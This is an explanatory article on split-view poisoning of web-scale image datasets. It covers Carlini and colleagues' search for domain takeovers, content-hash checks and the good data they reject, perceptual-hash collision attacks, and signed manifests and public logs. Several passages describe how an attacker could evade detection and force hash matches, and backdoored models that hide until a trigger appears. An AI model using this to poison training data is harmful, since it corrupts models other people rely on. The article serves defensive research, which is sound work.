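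The search in LAION-400M was less exact, because nobody had kept the original files. The team compared the CLIP vectors from the November 2021 release with those from its own downloads in April and August 2022, and counted an image as modified if the similarity was below 0.99. By that measure, 175 million images had changed by April and 183 million by August. Much of the April figure probably reflects differences in how the software processed the images, since site owners are unlikely to have replaced over 40 per cent of them in five months and then almost stopped.

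By August, 4.2 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains had at least one modified image, too many to inspect, so the team sampled a few thousand, including the 700 with the most modified images. Some still belonged to their original owners, some were for sale, and others had redacted records. None looked malicious, and the paper reports no match for the signature in LAION-400M. But the sample covered only about one in a thousand of the domains with modified images.

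A careful attacker could easily have escaped this search. An attacker interested in particular captions might have bought many small domains, and in CC3M the team skipped any with ten images or fewer. In LAION-400M, domains with only a few dozen replaced images each would not have ranked among the 700 most modified. Images served for a month between two of the team's downloads and then removed would have appeared in neither. Break-ins would not match the signature either, since the domain keeps its owner. The team also searched only two of the ten datasets in its study.

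Carlini and colleagues wrote that they knew of no real poisoning attack on a web-scale dataset. That statement is now several years old, and their LAION-400M downloads ended before they published the method. The research literature still relies on their demonstration. When Hu and colleagues argued in October 2026 that poisoned documents can get into a web-scale crawl, they cited Carlini and colleagues' paper rather than an actual incident. The lack of a known incident is only weak evidence that no attack has taken place. The gibberish models that Zhang and colleagues trained behaved normally until somebody typed the trigger, so the owner of such a model would have little reason to look for a backdoor.

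## How does a content hash expose a changed file, and how much good data does it reject?

If a maintainer publishes the SHA-256 hash of every file next to its address, users can detect any later replacement, whoever made it. The check takes little computation but rejects a lot of good data. When Carlini and colleagues tried it on CC3M, it rejected about 62 per cent of the images still online after five years, and most of those rejected had presumably changed for ordinary reasons. A hash computed long after collection protects less than one computed at the time.

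### The check, step by step

Carlini and colleagues propose that the maintainer, or a third party whom users trust, computes a hash at capture time t_i from the file exactly as it arrived:

h_i = SHA-256(x_i)

The published row then contains url_i, c_i and h_i. At download time t_i', the user's downloader fetches x_i', computes SHA-256(x_i') and compares the result with h_i. It keeps the item if the hashes match and discards it otherwise.

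In the bakery example, the attacker's picture at /rye.jpg would have a different hash from the photograph of the loaf, so the second research group's downloader would drop it and the group would train on one fewer pair. Making the picture look like a loaf would not help the attacker, because the hash depends on the file's bytes, not on what the picture shows. He would need another file with the same hash. A random file has one chance in 2^256 (about 10^77) of matching, and no known method does much better than guessing.

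Every pair that passes the hash check is one the maintainer collected, so Carlini and colleagues call the protection against split-view poisoning perfect. An attacker can still remove items from the dataset by serving the wrong file, but can't add any.

Each hash is 32 bytes long, so the hashes for all 5.85 billion entries of LAION-5B would total about 187 gigabytes, a tiny fraction of the space the images take up.

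The choice of hash function matters somewhat. *Trainwreck* (2023), which describes an attack that damages image classifiers by altering their training data, recommends SHA-256 or SHA-512. Practical attacks on the older function MD5 can produce two files with the same hash, but only if the attacker makes both. Nobody has publicly shown how to match a file that somebody else made, so *Trainwreck* overstates the danger from expired domains when it warns that an attacker may easily pad a poisoned file until it matches the original's MD5 hash. An attacker could still put a harmless picture on his own site before the crawl and afterwards replace it with a poisoned one that has the same MD5 hash. SHA-256 prevents this too, so there is little reason to use anything weaker.

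### What the user still has to trust

The hashes are stored in the same table as the addresses, so anyone who can edit the table can replace both. The NSA guidance recommends digital signatures for datasets, which would let users detect edits by outsiders but not by a dishonest maintainer.

The content also has to be clean when the maintainer computes the hash. If a domain already has a new owner by then, the hash will match the new owner's picture, and the check will accept that picture from then on.

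A hash cannot expose a file that changed before the hash was computed, which can happen when a dataset's captions are older than its images. *DataComp* (2023) says its team built CommonPool by taking image addresses and alt-text from Common Crawl files dating from 2014 to November 2022, then downloading the images. A caption from a 2014 web page could therefore be paired with an image downloaded about eight years later. The published table includes a SHA-256 hash for each image, with the note "Safeguard for data poisoning", but the hash can only guard against changes made after the team's download. The team's filters removed sexual images, offensive captions and near-copies of test images, but not images that didn't match their captions, so an unrelated but harmless-looking image could have passed.

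The hash has to be computed from the original bytes. The DataComp team shrank its images to at most 512 pixels on the longer side, and img2dataset by default resizes every image to 256 by 256 pixels and saves it as a new JPEG. A hash of such a processed copy would be almost useless, because each user would have to reproduce the processing exactly to get the same bytes. According to its PyPI page, img2dataset hashes the raw file. The DataComp team downloaded its images with img2dataset, so CommonPool's hashes should come from the files as the websites served them.

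Carlini and colleagues point out that the "joined" version of LAION-5B contained hashes of the text of each URL and caption rather than of the images. These hashes stay the same even if the image at the URL changes.

### The cost in CC3M

In 2023 Carlini and colleagues downloaded the CC3M addresses again and compared the hashes with those of their original images from 2018.

| Result in 2023 | Images | Share of all images | Share of live images |
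|---|---|---|---|
| No longer online | 0.4 million | 12% | n/a |
| Online, same hash | 1.1 million | 33% | 38% |
| Online, different hash | 1.8 million | 55% | 62% |

A user who kept only images with matching hashes would have had a third of the original dataset left. Dead links caused only a small part of the loss, and the hash check rejected the rest. If the decline had been steady, the dataset would have lost about 20 per cent of its remaining matching images each year, and half of them in a little over three years. This estimate is rough at best because it rests on only two dates and the decline may have been uneven. A site that rebuilds its image library, for example, can change thousands of files in one day.

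Most of the changes are probably routine, such as a crop, a resize or a re-encoding. Saving a JPEG again at a slightly different quality setting changes its bytes, and so does removing the metadata that a camera adds. Some servers send different formats to different browsers from the same address, so two downloads on the same day may not match even if nobody has tampered with the image. The check also rejects a sharper version of the same picture, even though that version would be better for training.

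Hashing the decoded pixels instead of the file would help only a little. The hash would stay the same after a change to the camera metadata or a lossless conversion. But saving a JPEG again usually alters many pixel values slightly, and one altered pixel is enough to change the hash. To accept such files, a check has to measure how similar two pictures are, and an attacker could exploit the differences it allows.

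For $60, an attacker could take over about 330 images in CC3M. To keep those out, the hash check would reject some 1.8 million others, or roughly 5,500 for each poisoned image.

Not all of the 1.8 million changed files were good data, though. *PyPI*'s documentation for img2dataset says some rejected images are still good and only slightly changed, so others may not be. When *Theia* (2026) re-downloaded part of Incidents1M, a URL-indexed collection of disaster and accident photographs, it had to guard against partial downloads and error pages disguised as images. In CC3M, a squatter's server returned an advertisement in place of every picture. Carlini and colleagues did not report how many of the changed files still showed the original picture, so we know only that at most 62 per cent of live images were good ones that the check would have rejected.

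### Which images remain

The harm from losing images depends on which ones are lost. The DataComp team trained small CLIP models on different parts of a pool of 12.8 million image-text pairs, for ten times the usual number of steps, and tested them on ImageNet.

| Training data | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole pool | 10.2% |
| Half with the highest CLIP scores | 10.6% |
| Random half | 4.5% |
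| Random quarter | 2.3% |

Removing the worse half of the pairs did not reduce accuracy, but removing a random half cut it by more than half. A hash check doesn't select pairs for caption quality, so its effect is probably closer to random removal. If so, keeping 38 per cent of the live images would give such a model an accuracy between those in the last two rows.

The damage should be smaller for a very large dataset, because the model still has plenty of fresh examples. Builders of such datasets already discard many images for the sake of quality. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* reports that 282.9 million images downloaded successfully in the DataComp crawl of April 2026, but only 147 million passed the team's own decoding and quality tests. Most of the rejected images were too small. A team that can discard 48 per cent of its downloads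 may be able to tolerate a strict hash check, but the check would be much harder on someone who needs CC3M in its original form.

The good data that a hash check rejects is unlikely to be a random sample. A file keeps the same bytes for years only if nobody edits it and no software converts it. A shop or newspaper that changes its publishing system may re-encode its whole image library, and the check would then drop every picture from that site. The remaining dataset would over-represent static sites, such as old personal pages and institutional archives. This is an inference from how files change, and nobody seems to have measured it.

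Dead links, a related kind of loss, appear to bias a dataset. CommonPool's table still holds measurements of images that have since gone offline, so they can be compared with the rest. Hong and colleagues found that images that failed to download were slightly larger, contained more faces and had higher CLIP scores, so the lost pairs were better than average by CLIP's measure. Hash mismatches may follow a different pattern, but the surviving third of a dataset may still not be representative of the whole.

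### Hashes computed too late

So far the maintainer has computed the hash at capture time. Suppose instead that somebody computes it at a later time t_h, after the dataset is published. A match then proves only that the user's file is the same as the one online at t_h. If a stranger bought the domain and replaced the picture before t_h, the stranger's picture will pass the check and the original will fail it.

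*Public Battery Field Data* (2026) brings together 37 public releases of battery measurements. Its team hashed all 7,209 files and compared the results with the publishers' checksums, which were available for 5,935 files and another 109 inside archives. All of these matched. For the remaining files, the team recorded its own hashes so that later users can confirm they have the same version. A match with a publisher's checksum ties a file to its publisher, but a match with the team's hash can't rule out a change made before the team downloaded the file.

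LAION-400M's image hashes appear to come from a download made after the original crawl. Carlini and colleagues report that the dataset now includes SHA-256 hashes of its images, which they had asked the maintainers to add. But only the CLIP vectors survive from the original images, and nobody can compute a file's hash from its CLIP vector. The hashes could date from the original crawl only if somebody computed them then and kept them.

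It is unclear which download that was. Carlini and colleagues made their own copies in April and August 2022, and they describe the data behind their backup list of hashes as "(near-)original". This suggests, but does not prove, that the LAION-400M hashes were computed from what websites were serving some months after the release. If so, they give no protection against changes made between the original crawl and that later download.

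The gap is probably not very dangerous in practice, since the team's limited search of its 2022 copies found nothing malicious. Somebody could also narrow the gap by comparing each hashed file with the original's surviving CLIP vector and keeping the hash only if the two were close. At the threshold the team used in its search, at most 233 million of the 408 million images from April 2022 would pass.

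Late hashing also misses files that are already offline. About 2.9 million of LAION-400M's images were on expired domains in 2022. Anyone hashing the dataset that summer would have had to leave the hash field empty for those images, which include images on domains that an attacker can buy. If a downloader skips the check when the hash field is empty, it will accept whatever the attacker serves from those domains. It has to reject rows without a hash, just as it rejects mismatches.

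A late hash is still much better than none, because domains keep expiring every year and the hash protects against every takeover after t_h. A late hash also rejects less good data than an early one, because websites have had less time to change their files.

Re-hashing the whole dataset every year without reviewing the changes would recover the harmless ones, but it would also certify any poison that had arrived since the last round. Under the NSA guidance, curators should re-download their data periodically to find changes. They should then verify that any changed data is clean, and remove altered items from the list or flag them for review.

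### What to do with a file that fails the check

When a file's hash does not match, it makes sense to try the download again first. A broken connection may have truncated the file, and a second attempt may deliver all of it. If the server sends the same wrong file twice, the file has probably changed.

Carlini and colleagues and the NSA both advise users to discard files that fail the hash check. Discarding needs no judgement, works at any scale, and is the right choice for a user who cares only about keeping poison out. But it also destroys evidence of attacks. Suppose an attacker bought some domains and served one picture under 1,000 captions about apples, as in the OpenCLIP experiment. Deleting every mismatched file would stop the attack, but the user would never learn that it had happened.

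The alternative is to quarantine the changed files, storing them apart from the training data until somebody has examined them. A user could then easily find a thousand copies of one picture, or see whether all the files on a site had changed together, as they would after a redesign or a sale. Looking at each of CC3M's 1.8 million changed images for one second would take 500 hours, which a determined team could manage, but LAION-5B has too many to check this way. Software would have to sort the files first, and an attacker could try to fool that software.

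A third possibility is to look for the original file elsewhere. The user doesn't need to trust the source, because he can check the file against the hash. *ScatSpotter* (2024), a dataset of photographs for detecting dog droppings, distributes its files through systems that identify them by their hash instead of their location. Changing a file changes its identifier, so users can download from any mirror. A user of CC3M could similarly take a copy from a web archive or another laboratory and accept it if the hash matched.

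The archives have large gaps, though. Hong and colleagues sampled 1,000 CommonPool addresses that no longer worked and found records for 21.3 per cent of them in the Wayback Machine, the largest public web archive. If the same share held for the 1.8 million changed images in CC3M, an archive could return at most about 380,000 of them. The real number would be lower, since some archived copies would date from after the change. Fetching an old version also overrides the decision of an owner who removed a picture for privacy.

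If the original image is gone for good, a maintainer can replace it with a similar one. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) selects replacements from about 25 million other public-domain images by visual similarity, size and other measures. This suits a dataset whose maintainers may legally store the pictures, but it works less well for images with web captions, because a caption written for one photograph may not fit a similar one.

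Users who care mainly about the size of a dataset can instead replace missing images from spare addresses. The *Theia* team wanted exactly 100,000 working images, so its software replaced each permanently failed download with one from the 1.7 million remaining addresses. The same method would work with hashes if the software accepted only files that matched. It would restore the number of images, but the bias towards static sites would remain because each replacement would also come from a site that had not changed its files.

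## Can approximate matching accept harmless edits without accepting poison?

The exact hash check rejected 1.8 million changed images in CC3M. Approximate matching can identify those that still look like the originals by comparing perceptual hashes or image vectors, and the better methods recognise a resized or re-encoded picture nearly every time. But none reliably keeps out an attacker who knows which check the user will run. Researchers have repeatedly altered one picture until its hash matched that of a completely different one. Approximate matching is useful for sorting files that fail an exact check, but a match doesn't prove that a file is safe to train on.

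### Why resizing barely changes a perceptual hash

A perceptual hash is a fingerprint designed to stay nearly the same when somebody resizes or re-encodes an image. One of the simplest, the average hash, shrinks the image to an 8 by 8 grid of grey squares and calculates their average brightness. It then writes a 1 for each square brighter than the average and a 0 for the rest, which gives 64 bits. The size of the original hardly matters because every copy is reduced to the same grid. Saving the image again as a JPEG alters many pixels slightly, but most of these changes cancel out within a square.

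Perceptual hashing methods typically transform a picture, extract a few features from it, and round each feature to a discrete value, as Hao, Luo and colleagues (2021) describe in *It's Not What It Looks Like*. The widely used pHash takes its features from the picture's broad patterns of light and dark and produces a 64-bit hash.

To compare two hashes, the user counts the bits that differ:

d(h, h') = number of differing bits / total number of bits

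The user accepts the new file if d is at most a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, two 64-bit hashes may differ in up to 12 bits.

Kakao Brain publishes a pHash for each of COYO-700M's 747 million images, and together the hashes take up about 6 gigabytes. A laboratory that kept only shrunken copies of its images could still check them against these hashes, whereas a SHA-256 check needs the original bytes. Carlini and colleagues note that the pHash values allow benign changes but are not robust against an attacker.

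### Comparing vectors

The second method accepts a new picture if its vector, from a model such as CLIP, is close enough to the original's.

Designers can also build a perceptual hash on such a model. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021) describes NeuralHash, which Apple designed to find known child abuse images among users' uploads. Apple trained a network to turn each image into a vector of 128 numbers, so that a picture and its scaled or cropped versions get similar vectors and different pictures get dissimilar ones. NeuralHash then records which side of each of 96 planes the vector falls on, which gives a 96-bit hash.

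Carlini and colleagues' search of LAION-400M shows how a vector comparison can wrongly reject images that no attacker has changed. Their threshold was a cosine similarity of 0.99, or an angle of about eight degrees. Used as an acceptance test, it would have rejected 175 million images in April 2022 and 183 million in August, many of them probably only because the software had processed them differently.

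The increase of 8 million over those four months probably better reflects how fast the pictures were actually changing. A maintainer who publishes vectors for checking should therefore also publish the exact model and steps for preparing an image, or users will reject unchanged pictures.

### Where to set the threshold

A strict threshold discards good data, while a loose one lets real changes through. Hao and colleagues report several pHash distances that show how narrow the range is between too strict and too loose.

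| Comparison | pHash distance |
|---|---|
| A picture and a slightly cropped, rotated or stretched copy | 0.095 on average |
| A news-style photograph and a version with a defaced flag and an added one | 0.125 |
| Threshold used in their image-search tests | 0.2 |
| Level at which a typical search returned 100,000 unrelated images | 0.47 |

The distances for the harmless edits had a standard deviation of 0.039. If they were roughly normally distributed, a threshold strict enough to reject the picture with the altered flags would also reject about a fifth of the harmless copies. The flags are not an unusual case. Hao and colleagues compared 2,010 manipulated pictures from the internet with their originals, and more than half of the pairs were less than 0.2 apart. An attacker who has the original picture and needs only a small change, such as a trigger pattern in one corner, might pass the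 check without any special technique.

An unrelated picture is much easier to catch. In the same tests, a search at the 0.2 threshold returned only a few unrelated images from a collection of about 1.28 million. A dataset user compares each new file with just one stored hash, so an unrelated replacement would almost never match.

The choice of hash also matters. In *Squint Hard Enough*, Prokos, Fendley and colleagues (2023) studied Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Facebook's PDQ, which large platforms use to find known illegal images. With thresholds just strict enough to keep 157 distinct photographs apart, PDQ recognised at least 99 per cent of cropped copies but at most 54 per cent of JPEG-compressed ones. The paper does not explain why compression did more harm than cropping, which removed most of the picture. Re-encoding is one of the most common routine changes on the web, so a maintainer would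 want to test a hash on real re-downloads before relying on it.

Hashes based on neural networks seem to do better. In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them on edits such as compression, cropping and rotation. On average, each hash recognised more than 99 per cent of the edited copies. Six also wrongly matched no more than 0.1 per cent of unrelated pairs.

### How a different picture can match

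These error rates all apply to pictures that nobody designed to pass the check falsely. An attacker can deliberately work towards a match because a perceptual hash keeps so little of the picture. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, and pHash reduces them to 64 bits, so a huge number of different pictures share each hash.

SHA-256 also maps many files to each hash, but a near miss doesn't help an attacker get closer. A perceptual hash changes gradually as the picture changes, which lets it tolerate re-encoding but also lets an attacker tell whether a small alteration has brought the hash closer to the target. In *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions*, Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer (2020) used this property to make unrelated images match exactly, with tiny alterations, for nearly every image pair and type of hash they tried.

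Struppek and colleagues tested NeuralHash on a larger scale. They tried to alter 10,000 ordinary images so that each had the hash of a dog photograph, choosing the closest of 20,580 hashes for each image. They succeeded with 90.8 per cent, and most of the altered images still looked much the same. Their task was easier than a dataset attacker's in one respect, because they could choose which hash to match, while an attacker must match the one in the row he controls. But they required all 96 bits to match, and a check with a threshold would accept a partial match.

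Prokos and colleagues tested targeted attacks by drawing 30 random pairs of pictures and altering the first in each pair so that its hash matched the second's. At their baseline thresholds, this worked for all 30 pairs with PDQ and for 17 with PhotoDNA, and a tuned attack reached 90 per cent with PhotoDNA. A stricter threshold would not have stopped the attack on PDQ, because longer runs produced identical hashes for every pair. Those pictures had conspicuous visual noise, which might alert a human reviewer but would matter little in a dataset that nobody looks through.

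Other well-known results are less relevant here because they concern detection avoidance, in which somebody changes a banned picture slightly so that it no longer matches. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) distinguishes this from forced matches. Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, achieved avoidance for more than 99.9 per cent of images. Hao and colleagues used it to hide pictures from the first page of results on two commercial image-search engines every time. Avoidance is a serious weakness in a filter for illegal images, but a dataset check rejects a picture that no longer matches, so a poisoner gains nothing from it.

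Carlini and colleagues cite both of these avoidance studies to argue that a perceptual hash would not meaningfully prevent poisoning. The argument is sound, but the experiments on forced matches support it much better.

An attacker also has advantages against a dataset that he lacks against a content platform. Prokos and colleagues point out that platforms guard their lists of hashes and have staff review the matches. A dataset's hashes have to be public so that users can check their downloads, and a matching file goes straight into the training data. The attacker can work from the published hash without having the original picture.

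The check would still make the attack more expensive. In the OpenCLIP experiment, one picture could serve for all 1,000 captions, but with perceptual hashes each copy would have to be altered separately to match its own row's hash. A full PhotoDNA run took Prokos and colleagues about four hours on a desktop computer with a consumer graphics card, though they expected better code to be faster. At that speed, a thousand runs would take 4,000 hours, or about a week on 24 machines. That would be an obstacle for an attacker with $60, but not for a well-funded one.

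None of these experiments trained a model on the altered pictures, so nobody has shown how much of the poison's effect survives the alterations. The experiments also didn't test CLIP vectors with a threshold of 0.99. NeuralHash also starts from a vector, which suggests that comparing CLIP vectors would have a similar weakness, but such a strict threshold could make the comparison harder to fool.

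### Newer hashes

Recent work has made perceptual hashes harder to evade, but an integrity check needs them to reject poisoned pictures that are made to match. Sun and colleagues tested eight hashes, including DINOHash, a 2025 design, and two variants of CertPHash, which was trained to give provable guarantees against small changes. An attacker with full knowledge of the system could still make a picture stop matching in 98.6 per cent of attempts on average.

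Sun and colleagues reduced this to 11.8 per cent with two measures. The first repeats each comparison many times with random noise added to both pictures and takes the majority result, which on its own reduced the figure to 43.8 per cent. The second makes a small protective change to the original picture before publication. A dataset maintainer could use the first measure, although it requires considerable computing. They could not use the second because the pictures are already on other people's websites.

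They did not test forced matches, and their results show why resistance to evasion is weak evidence that a check will reject poison. A check that accepts every image is impossible to evade, but it also accepts poisoned images. One CertPHash variant, C-PDQ, was among the hardest to evade once they had added their defence, but in their set-up it matched every pair of unrelated images, with or without the defence.

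### The same idea for text

For text, a common approximate check compares short runs of words. The user lists every sequence of five consecutive words in the old page (set A) and in the new one (set B), and computes the Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = sequences in both sets / sequences in either set

Identical pages score 1, and pages with no five-word sequence in common score 0.

Suppose a page has 1,000 words and no repeated sequences. It contains 996 five-word sequences, because the last one starts at word 996. An attacker then inserts k new words at a single point in the middle. The insertion breaks the four sequences that ran across that point, so 992 survive. The new page has 996 + k sequences, and if none of the new ones occurred in the old page, the two pages together have 996 + (996 + k) − 992 = 1,000 + k different sequences. The similarity is therefore

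J = 992 / (1,000 + k)

With 50 new words, the page scores 0.94. If the user accepts any score of 0.8 or higher, the attacker can add up to 240 words. The unchanged text around the insertion provides the match, so the attacker doesn't have to search for one.

The score falls much faster when corrections are scattered. Replacing one word in the middle of the page breaks five sequences and creates five new ones. If an editor replaces m words that are well apart, the score is (996 − 5m) / (996 + 5m), which falls below 0.8 at the 23rd replacement. A check with this threshold would reject a page after 23 scattered spelling corrections but accept one with a 240-word advertisement in the middle. It would also accept a page with the single word "not" inserted, which scores 0.99 even though the insertion may reverse the meaning of a sentence.

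Real pages change in messier ways. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset of German academic web pages, includes the dated versions needed to measure these changes.

### Sorting the files that fail

Approximate matching is most useful after an exact hash check has failed. Files with a matching SHA-256 hash can go straight into the training set. For the others, the software compares perceptual hashes or vectors to separate pictures that resemble the originals from those that do not.

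If the software processes both versions the same way, a large difference is fairly reliable evidence that the picture has changed, because a poisoner has no reason to fake one. A small difference usually means a routine edit, but a careful attacker would also try to produce one, so it doesn't show that the file is safe. Users who add these files to the training set get more data but accept the risk that some are poisoned.

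Sorting makes human review practical. If 95 per cent of CC3M's 1.8 million changed images were close to their originals, 90,000 would remain, and looking at each for one second would take 25 hours instead of the 500 needed for the full set.

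## Who has to publish the hashes, and who checks them?

A content hash works only if somebody publishes the hash of the right file and the user's software compares it with the download. Before 2023 this rarely happened. LAION's hashes covered the wrong object, and most download scripts ignored the good hashes that came with two older datasets. After Carlini and colleagues disclosed the attack, six datasets added hashes of their images, but the most popular downloader still checks them only if the user enables the check. The table of hashes also needs protection. Ordinary digital signatures can provide much of it, and Carlini and colleagues propose public logs that would go further.

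### Hashes that protected nothing

Every row in the "joined" release of LAION-5B had a hash, but LAION computed it from the text of the address and caption, not from the image. As Romain Beaumont (2022) explains in LAION's release post, the watermark and safety scores also came as separate tables, and users needed a key to match each score to the right row. A hash of the address and caption works well as that key.

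It is useless as an integrity check because both inputs come from the table itself, so every row would pass if a user recomputed it.

Users can't tell any of this from a column labelled "hash". In July 2023 a Hugging Face user asked how to check the hash in LAION's high-resolution subset (qqlu1992, 2023, *hash in the metadata*). The discussion page shows no reply.

PubFig and FaceScrub both published cryptographic hashes of their images, PubFig from version 1.2 onwards, but neither provided an official downloader. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular user-written download scripts for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could verify the hashes. The FaceScrub script did so by default, while PubFig users had to run a separate program. The other ten scripts would have accepted an attacker's image without checking its hash.

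### What changed after the disclosure

Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets in their original study and suggested adding SHA-256 hashes. The maintainers of six datasets added them, though three of the six are parts of LAION-5B. The table below also includes later datasets.

| Dataset | Fingerprint of the image |
|---|---|
| PubFig, FaceScrub | Cryptographic hash, already present |
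| CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M | SHA-256, added after the disclosure |
| LAION-5B (three parts) | Added after the disclosure; accounts of the type differ |
| COYO-700M | Perceptual hash only |
| VGG Face | None |
| CommonPool (2023) | SHA-256 |
| MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb, OBELISC (2023) | None when Carlini and colleagues checked |
| Re-LAION-5B (2024) | Hash of each image file |

The three 2023 datasets without hashes came out after the first version of the paper, so publishing the attack was not enough to make all new maintainers publish hashes. CommonPool's team did include them, explicitly as a safeguard against poisoning. The survey by Carlini and colleagues ends in 2023, so it doesn't measure how common hashes are among datasets released in 2025 and 2026.

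The entry for Re-LAION-5B is based on heise online's description. In its announcement, *Releasing Re-LAION-5B*, LAION (2024) says it computed hashes for the original images in early 2023, in response to the study. That was about a year after the table came out, so the hashes cannot reveal a replacement made in that first year. LAION describes them as MD5 and SHA-1 hashes, but Carlini and colleagues report SHA-256. The downloader's documentation uses MD5 in its example, right after naming LAION-5B as a dataset with hashes, which fits LAION's account better. Users can tell which type they have by its length, since an MD5 hash has 32 hexadecimal characters and a SHA-256 hash has 64.

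The hashes later had a second use, when LAION had to remove links to child abuse images. Child protection organisations gave LAION lists of hashes of known illegal files, and LAION compared these with its own hashes and removed the matching links without opening them. A maintainer who isn't very worried about poisoning may still want hashes for this purpose, although exact matching misses an illegal image that a website has re-encoded.

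### The check is off by default

Carlini and colleagues also added a verification option to img2dataset, which the user has to switch on. They therefore overstate its effect when they write that it prevents the attack for anyone using the tool.

According to the tool's documentation on PyPI, the compute_hash setting defaults to SHA-256, so the tool hashes every raw image and stores the hash with the download. A separate setting, verify_hash, specifies which column of the input table contains the published hashes and what type they are. It defaults to "None", so the tool compares no hashes. The documentation presents the check as an option for people who want to be "extra safe".

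One reason for this default is that the tool can't check a list that has no hashes or determine what a column contains. Another is that verification also discards good data. But the same documentation links to example commands for the well-known datasets, and many users probably copy them. A maintainer who added the verification setting to those commands would protect people who have never heard of the attack.

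A laboratory that downloaded CC3M with the default settings, which resize every picture, can still check what it downloaded. It no longer has the original files, but it has their SHA-256 hashes and can compare them with the published ones without downloading anything again. This would not work for LAION-5B if the published hashes are MD5, because neither type of hash can be converted into the other.

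LAION claims in its announcement that its hashes ensure that no unknown images enter a training set when users download from the links. That holds only for users who turn the check on. They have to know about it first, and the Hugging Face page where LAION distributes the English part of the safer version has no dataset card, which is where instructions usually appear.

### When somebody alters the table

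All of these checks assume that the table is genuine. An attacker who could edit the table would have much more control than one who buys domains. He could point a row to his own server and insert the hash of his own picture, so that his picture would pass the check and the original would fail. He could also write the captions, which a domain buyer cannot change.

An attacker might not need to break into the maintainer's account, because popular datasets circulate in copies. In the original release post, Beaumont thanked the-eye.eu for hosting a copy of all of LAION-5B. When LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023, it took down every accessible version it knew of, and it didn't release the revised one until August 2024. Anyone who wanted the table in those eight months had to find an old copy. Without a trusted fingerprint of the whole table, they could not tell whether someone had changed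 a few thousand rows.

The simplest remedy is to hash the table as well as the images, and publish the table's hash somewhere else, such as in the paper that describes the dataset. The table files for the English part of the safer Re-LAION-5B total 467 gigabytes. A machine hashing 500 megabytes a second would need about 16 minutes to check them, far less than the time it takes to download the images.

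A third party can also keep a separate record, as Carlini and colleagues do with their backup list of image hashes. An intruder who changed a maintainer's table would also have to change that list to avoid a mismatch. Hash Archive, a public service, records the hashes of files at addresses across the web, but it can help only with addresses it has already crawled.

### Signed manifests

A separate hash is awkward when a dataset changes, because a printed paper can't be updated for every new version. A signed manifest solves this. It is a short file that lists every file in the release with its hash. The maintainer signs it with a private key that no one else holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

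For a URL-indexed dataset, the user would then make three comparisons:

1. The public key confirms that the maintainer signed the manifest and that nobody has altered it since.
2. The hashes in the manifest confirm that each file of the table is intact.
3. The hashes in the table confirm that each downloaded image is the one the maintainer hashed.

If the table of hashes is signed, even a copy from an unknown mirror is safe as long as the signature verifies. Transloadit's *Verify artifact manifests with b2sum and GNU Parallel*, a guide to checking ordinary software and backup files, notes that a hash alone does not establish who created a file. It advises getting the expected hash from a trusted channel, such as a signed manifest, and not from the same untrusted place as the file.

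Tools for signing the hashes already exist, and they are no harder to use for datasets than for other files. But LAION doesn't mention a signature in its announcement of Re-LAION-5B, and Carlini and colleagues don't mention one for the hashes added to the six datasets.

A signature does not help if the attacker steals the private key or the maintainer is dishonest. The holder of the key can sign two manifests, one for a clean table and one for a poisoned table, and give the second only to a particular laboratory. Both signatures would be valid, so the laboratory would notice only if it compared its manifest with somebody else's.

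### Public logs

Carlini and colleagues suggest adapting Certificate Transparency, a system from web security, to datasets. Many companies issue the certificates that browsers check, and any of them could issue one for a website to the wrong person. Certificate Transparency therefore puts certificates into public logs that anyone can read and whose operators can only add entries. A website's owner can search the logs for certificates they never requested. A similar log for datasets would record the address, caption and hash in every row, so that a maintainer could not quietly give different users different tables.

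Such logs typically use a Merkle tree, which condenses any number of entries into a single hash. Take a table with four rows, and let H be SHA-256:

a = H(row 1), b = H(row 2), c = H(row 3), d = H(row 4)

ab = H(a, b), cd = H(c, d)

root = H(ab, cd)

Changing any row changes the root, so two users can check that they have the same table by comparing their 32-byte roots.

The tree also lets a user check one row without having the others. To check row 3, the user needs d and ab from the log. The user computes c from the row, combines it with d to get cd, and combines ab with cd to get the root. If the result matches the published root, the row belongs to the table. Each doubling of the table adds one hash to the proof, so proving one of the 5.5 billion rows of Re-LAION-5B takes at most 33 hashes, or about one kilobyte. This would suit the many people who download only a subset.

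Now suppose the maintainer adds rows 5 and 6. Their combined hash is ef = H(H(row 5), H(row 6)), and the new root is

new root = H(root, ef)

A user who saved the old root gets ef from the log and repeats this calculation. If the result is the new root, the first four rows are unchanged. If somebody had edited row 2, the calculation would not give the new root, and the log's operator could not find a value of ef that made it do so without breaking SHA-256.

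The operator of a log could still show different roots to different users, so independent parties have to collect and compare the roots. They also have to check the entries, because a log records poisoned rows too and helps only if somebody notices them. Website owners have an obvious reason to watch certificate logs for false certificates in their own names. It is less clear who would watch billions of dataset rows, though a program could easily flag an update that changed the hashes of every image on one domain.

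Deletion is a harder problem, because a permanent public log of LAION-5B's rows would still contain the links to abuse images. A log could store only the hash of each row, but people with an old copy of the table could still use a list of individual deletions to find the links that LAION wanted to hide. LAION avoided this by also removing a much larger number of other rows, about 65 million in the less strict version, so that comparing the old and new tables does not single out the illegal links. A dataset log would have to group its deletions in a similar way.

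Carlini and colleagues propose this log as future work. They also suggest a public log of the downloader's released versions, because an attacker who slips a malicious module into the downloader could make it skip the hash check. This second log would at least show whether everyone is running the same version.

### What the official guidance asks for

In their joint guidance of May 2025, the NSA and its partners ask curators to re-download the data periodically and users to compare hashes. They also recommend digital signatures, which could cover the table of hashes. ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* lists the guidance's three main subjects as the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift, and includes verifying data integrity among its ten general steps.

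The curator's part is more difficult. A funded maintainer can afford to download LAION-5B again, but reviewing the changes is harder. If Re-LAION-5B's images changed as fast as LAION-400M's did in 2022, by about 2 per cent in four months, roughly 100 million more images would change in the same time.

Periodic checks by the curator also can't replace the user's own hash comparison. A web server can send different files to different visitors, so an attacker with a copy of the original picture could send it to the curator and the poisoned one to everybody else. A user who compares hashes would still catch the replacement.

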